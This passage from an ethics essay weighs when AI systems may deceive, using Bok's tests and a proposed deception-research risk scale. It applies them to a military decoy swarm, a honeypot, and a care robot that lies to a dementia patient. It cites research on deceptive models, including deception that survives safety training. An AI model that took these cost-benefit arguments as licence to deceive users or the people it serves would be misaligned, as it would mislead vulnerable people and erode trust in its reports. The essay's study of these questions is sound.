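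### Could the deceiver defend it in public?

Bok's next test is whether reasonable people would accept the lie if they knew about it. The deceiver should consult colleagues and friends, and also people with different outlooks and loyalties. Fullinwider explains that the deceiver's own judgement isn't enough because people planning a lie easily convince themselves that it serves a good cause, while people who have been lied to seldom agree.

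One of Bok's examples is a recruiter who invents unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees react. The recruiter is proud of the method because it gives her fuller references. It doesn't occur to her that an employer could remember a rumour and deny someone a promotion because of it, or that another recruiter might do the same to her.

Colleagues may share the deceiver's blind spots. EBSCO, summarising Bok's book, notes that even in medicine and law, the people who make the rules often take deception for granted. A panel of engineers and officers might similarly overlook a swarm's effects on farmers living under its flight path. Roff's *AI Deception* called for psychologists, lawyers, ethicists and people who know the military mission to help analyse AI deception. Bok's test would also include some of the people the deception could harm.

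A consequentialist values publicity mainly because it corrects biased estimates, and might still accept a secret deception if sure it did more good than harm. A Kantian would tend to see publicity as part of what makes a policy acceptable, since people cannot agree to one that is hidden from them.

Deception can often work when only its details are secret. A company can announce that its network contains decoys without revealing which machines they are. In the Tularosa study, professional attackers who knew that there might be deception still wasted much of their effort on decoys. A deception that would fail as soon as people learned of the general policy may be exploiting trust they had good reason to give.

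### Have the people deceived agreed to it?

Poker players agree to a game in which others may bluff. A consequentialist can treat their consent as evidence that they expect to enjoy the game and won't feel betrayed. For a Kantian, consent matters more directly, because the players have accepted bluffing as part of the game.

Consent covers only what people have agreed to. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes the people who played Diplomacy against Meta's Cicero as consenting players. But nobody explicitly told Cicero's 82 opponents that one of the players was an AI, and their messages gave no sign that anyone had worked it out. They had accepted broken alliances by joining the game, but it's much less clear that they had accepted a false identity.

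Outside games, opponents rarely consent to being deceived. An intruder hasn't agreed to be misled by a decoy computer, but he has little reason to complain because he had no right to use it. Soldiers haven't agreed to be deceived either, but they know that the law of war permits ruses. Nearby civilians haven't agreed to any risk from the deception, so consent can't justify exposing them to it.

### Is it necessary, and is it proportionate?

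Even if no honest alternative exists, a deception fails the necessity test if it could achieve its purpose while lasting less time, reaching fewer people or creating a less serious error. A deception that passes this test is still disproportionate if the remaining harm is too great for what it achieves. A false launch signal might be the only way to save one supply truck, and so pass the necessity test, but it would be grossly disproportionate if it risked starting a nuclear war.

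Both tests follow from consequentialism, since unnecessary harm is a waste and disproportionate harm outweighs the benefit. A Kantian would accept them as further limits on otherwise permissible deceptions, but not as an excuse for forbidden ones. On this view, an army may not put a red cross on an ammunition truck even if nothing else would save the truck. A consequentialist could usually reach the same answer by counting the later danger to real ambulances, but would have to accept that there could be exceptions.

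Some frameworks combine the two approaches. *The Doctrine of Cyber Effect* (2023), which concerns deception in network defence, proposes five principles: goodwill, deontology (acting from duty), no harm, transparency and fairness. These principles can still conflict. For instance, full transparency about a decoy's location would be fair to an intruder but leave the network's users less safe.

### Deception Research Levels

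Starace and colleagues propose a way to decide how carefully researchers should handle deceptive systems, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that study dangerous germs. It scores a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

- how many ethical principles its misuse could violate, out of doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability (whether people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it),
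- how severe the harm could be,
- how hard it would be to reverse,
- how many people it could affect, and
- how vulnerable those people are.

The highest score decides the level. Each level keeps the safeguards of the lower ones and adds its own, as the table summarises.

| Level | Possible harm | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience to individuals, with immediate correction | Ethics approval, documentation, disclosure of the deception |
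| 2 | Recoverable harm to individuals or small groups | Access logs, isolated code, less technical detail in publications |
| 3 | Significant harm to a community or platform, hard to reverse | Methods to detect and counter the deception, monitoring, an emergency stop, outside review |
| 4 | Irreversible or society-wide harm | Vetted staff, notice to a government or regulator, an independent security audit, restricted publication |

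Starace and colleagues classified eight published projects, including Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. That experiment scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average is 2, but it goes to level 3 because it violates several ethical principles at once. A system that generated amendments to real American bills while hiding which company would benefit reached level 4.

Using the highest score keeps an average from hiding a serious danger in one dimension, much as the ledger keeps one party's gain from hiding another's loss. It also helps that the level depends on what a system could do, whatever its makers intend, because others can reuse a published method for different purposes and reviewers can't easily verify motives. The level 3 requirement to develop countermeasures is also sensible, though Starace and colleagues admit that researchers don't yet know how to meet it for deception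 that survives safety training.

The rule also magnifies scoring errors. Suppose a project should score 2 on every dimension, and a reviewer has a one in ten chance of scoring each dimension a level too high. The chance that the project is placed at level 3 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Starace and colleagues scored all eight cases themselves, so nobody knows how well independent reviewers would agree.

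They also scored their own project, a character in a text-based game that misleads players mostly through true statements. They gave it a score of 2 for reversibility, although they wrote that its design had no demonstrated defence. The targets were language models in a game, which supports a low one, but an outside reviewer might have been stricter.

Level 4 poses a bigger problem for decoys because it includes any mechanism "designed or optimized to evade detection". Taken literally, this would put a camouflage net in the highest category. Starace and colleagues evidently don't read it that way, because they put a game-playing agent at level 1 even though it chooses actions that make its true role harder to identify. The rule would be clearer if it distinguished hiding from an opponent, which a decoy has to do, from hiding from the people responsible for the system, which should always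 raise the level.

The framework is voluntary and covers research, not use in the field. None of the eight cases involves robots. Its score also leaves out benefits. A level therefore determines which precautions a laboratory should take, but not whether the system is worth building or when anyone should use it.

### A decoy swarm

Suppose an army plans to protect its convoys with a swarm that sends false signals. The swarm saves three vehicles per mission if the deception holds and loses one if the enemy sees through it, which happens a quarter of the time. Leaving aside the risk of misleading its own side, the swarm saves an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1, or two vehicles per mission. If misleading its own side would destroy 60 vehicles, *s* must stay below one in 30 for the swarm to save more vehicles than it loses. The earlier limit, also based on a loss of 60 vehicles, was one in 20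 because it did not include the chance that the enemy sees through the deception.

For the villagers, however, *g* may be negative, because debris falls when the enemy is fooled and fires at the decoys. A higher chance of success then makes things worse for them. The army can reduce this harm by flying the decoys over open country, even if a route over the village would be more convincing. Necessity and proportionality would both favour that change.

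The honest alternatives are to spread the vehicles out, armour them better or cancel the trip. If these leave many more soldiers exposed, a consequentialist has a strong case for the decoys. A Kantian could accept the decoys too, as long as they imitate military targets and don't exploit protected signals, since exploiting those signals could amount to perfidy. The army could publicly defend a policy of using decoys without revealing any particular mission.

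This case is strongest for approved signals in a war that has already begun. In a crisis before a war, the wrong mark could be a government that mistakes a diversion for an attack, so *c* becomes enormous. The case is also weaker if the swarm invents its own signals, because reviewers can't estimate *s* for a signal that doesn't exist yet. If the swarm came from a research project, the possible deaths alone would probably put that project at level 4.

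### A network honeypot

An ordinary honeypot is the easiest of the three systems to justify, because *s* is small and whoever it deceives has usually reached it by breaking in. Fixing flaws and blocking intruders are honest alternatives, but they may not reveal that someone is already inside. Even a strict Kantian might accept a honeypot that is merely present on the network, since its operator promises nothing to anyone.

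The main risk is that an intruder will take over the honeypot and use it to attack outsiders. Pelletier and Kabay (2003), in *Liability and ethics of honeypots*, called the legal side of this problem downstream liability and reported that no published court ruling had yet directly decided who was responsible. Outsiders gain little or nothing from the honeypot, so its owner should keep the risk to them very low by blocking outgoing attacks or using a decoy that intruders can't take over.

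A router that moves visitors to a fake site needs more care. Let *p* be the chance that a visitor is an attacker, *B* the benefit of diverting an attacker and *H* the harm of diverting a customer. Diversion does more good than harm when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is €2,000 and *H* is €500, the router should divert a visitor only when *p* is above 20 per cent. Below that, it could ask the visitor to log in again, which is honest and takes little effort. If the pharmacy checks the fake site's orders every hour and fills the real ones, *H* might fall to €50 and the threshold to about 2.4 per cent. Correcting mistakes quickly therefore protects customers and lets the defender act on weaker suspicions. But the threshold should not drop so far that diverting more customers cancels the improvement.

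A smaller deception is sometimes enough. *Planning Cost-Effective Deceptive Resource Denial* describes making a real computer look like a honeypot, so that attackers leave for fear of being recorded. This doesn't keep anyone on a fake site, but the defender learns less about the attackers.

### A care robot

The comparison with an honest alternative matters most for Maria's robot. Suppose that telling her that her husband will be home soon gives her 60 minutes of calm, or 120 minutes of distress if she realises it isn't true. Compared with saying nothing, the lie helps her on average if the chance of discovery is below one in three (60/180).

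But suppose asking how she and Steven met would give her 45 calm minutes. The lie then adds only 15 calm minutes if she believes it. If she doesn't, she loses those 45 minutes and has the two hours of distress, so the limit on the chance of discovery falls to 15/180, or one in 12. In late-stage dementia, the chance may be lower than that. In an earlier stage, when her memory is better on some days than others, it could easily be higher.

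The effects on the care home should be counted separately from the effects on Maria. If the lie saves staff time, the home may gain even when Maria loses, and its gain shouldn't make up for her loss. So someone outside the home, ideally someone who knows her, should help judge whether the lie works.

A consequentialist could accept the lie if it still worked better than the question in a fair trial. A strict Kantian would reject the lie but would let the robot change the subject. Consent could bring the two positions closer if Maria had recorded earlier that she would want such comfort, although a very strict Kantian could still object to the false statement.

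Research on such a robot would belong at level 3 or higher, because it affects people who are less able to protect themselves. The EU AI Act's ban probably doesn't cover the lie, but even a legal lie can fail Bok's first test.

### Conditions to build in

The same few conditions help in all three cases, as the next table shows.

| Condition | Decoy swarm | Network honeypot | Care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
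| A named class of marks | Enemy sensors and weapon crews | Intruders | One patient, under an agreed care plan |
| A time limit | Signals stop when the mission ends | Diversion ends unless a person renews it | The plan lapses unless a doctor renews it |
| Truthful reports to the principal | Positions, losses and false signals sent | Attacks on real and fake machines, listed separately | What the robot told her and how she reacted |
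| A record for later review | Signals, targets and the reasons for choosing them | Every diverted visitor, including mistakes | Each lie and the honest alternatives tried first |

Specifying which targets the system may deceive lets testers measure *s* by counting how often it deceives anyone else. The system has to be able to recognise those targets. If the swarm can't tell an enemy radar from a neutral country's, limiting its deception to "enemy sensors" is inadequate, and it needs a geographical limit as well.

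A time limit reduces the chance of discovery and the number of people who are accidentally exposed to the deception. It also means that someone has to check whether the original reason still holds when the limit expires. Maria's illness will progress, and a lie that suits her now may later frighten or confuse her.

Truthful reporting is more complicated when an AI system deceives the person it serves. If Maria received a full account of the lies, she would lose whatever comfort they give her, so her doctor or a relative would have to receive it on her behalf. It should not go only to the care home, which has its own interest in a quiet patient.

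Keeping records can conflict with secrecy. A swarm that transmits its log may reveal its position, but if one drone holds the only copy, the log may be lost with it. The drones could store encrypted copies on one another so that investigators can recover the log from any that return. If none return, investigators would still have the list of signals that the commander approved beforehand. That list would be much less useful if the swarm could change its own signals, so a person should approve each new signal before the swarm uses it.
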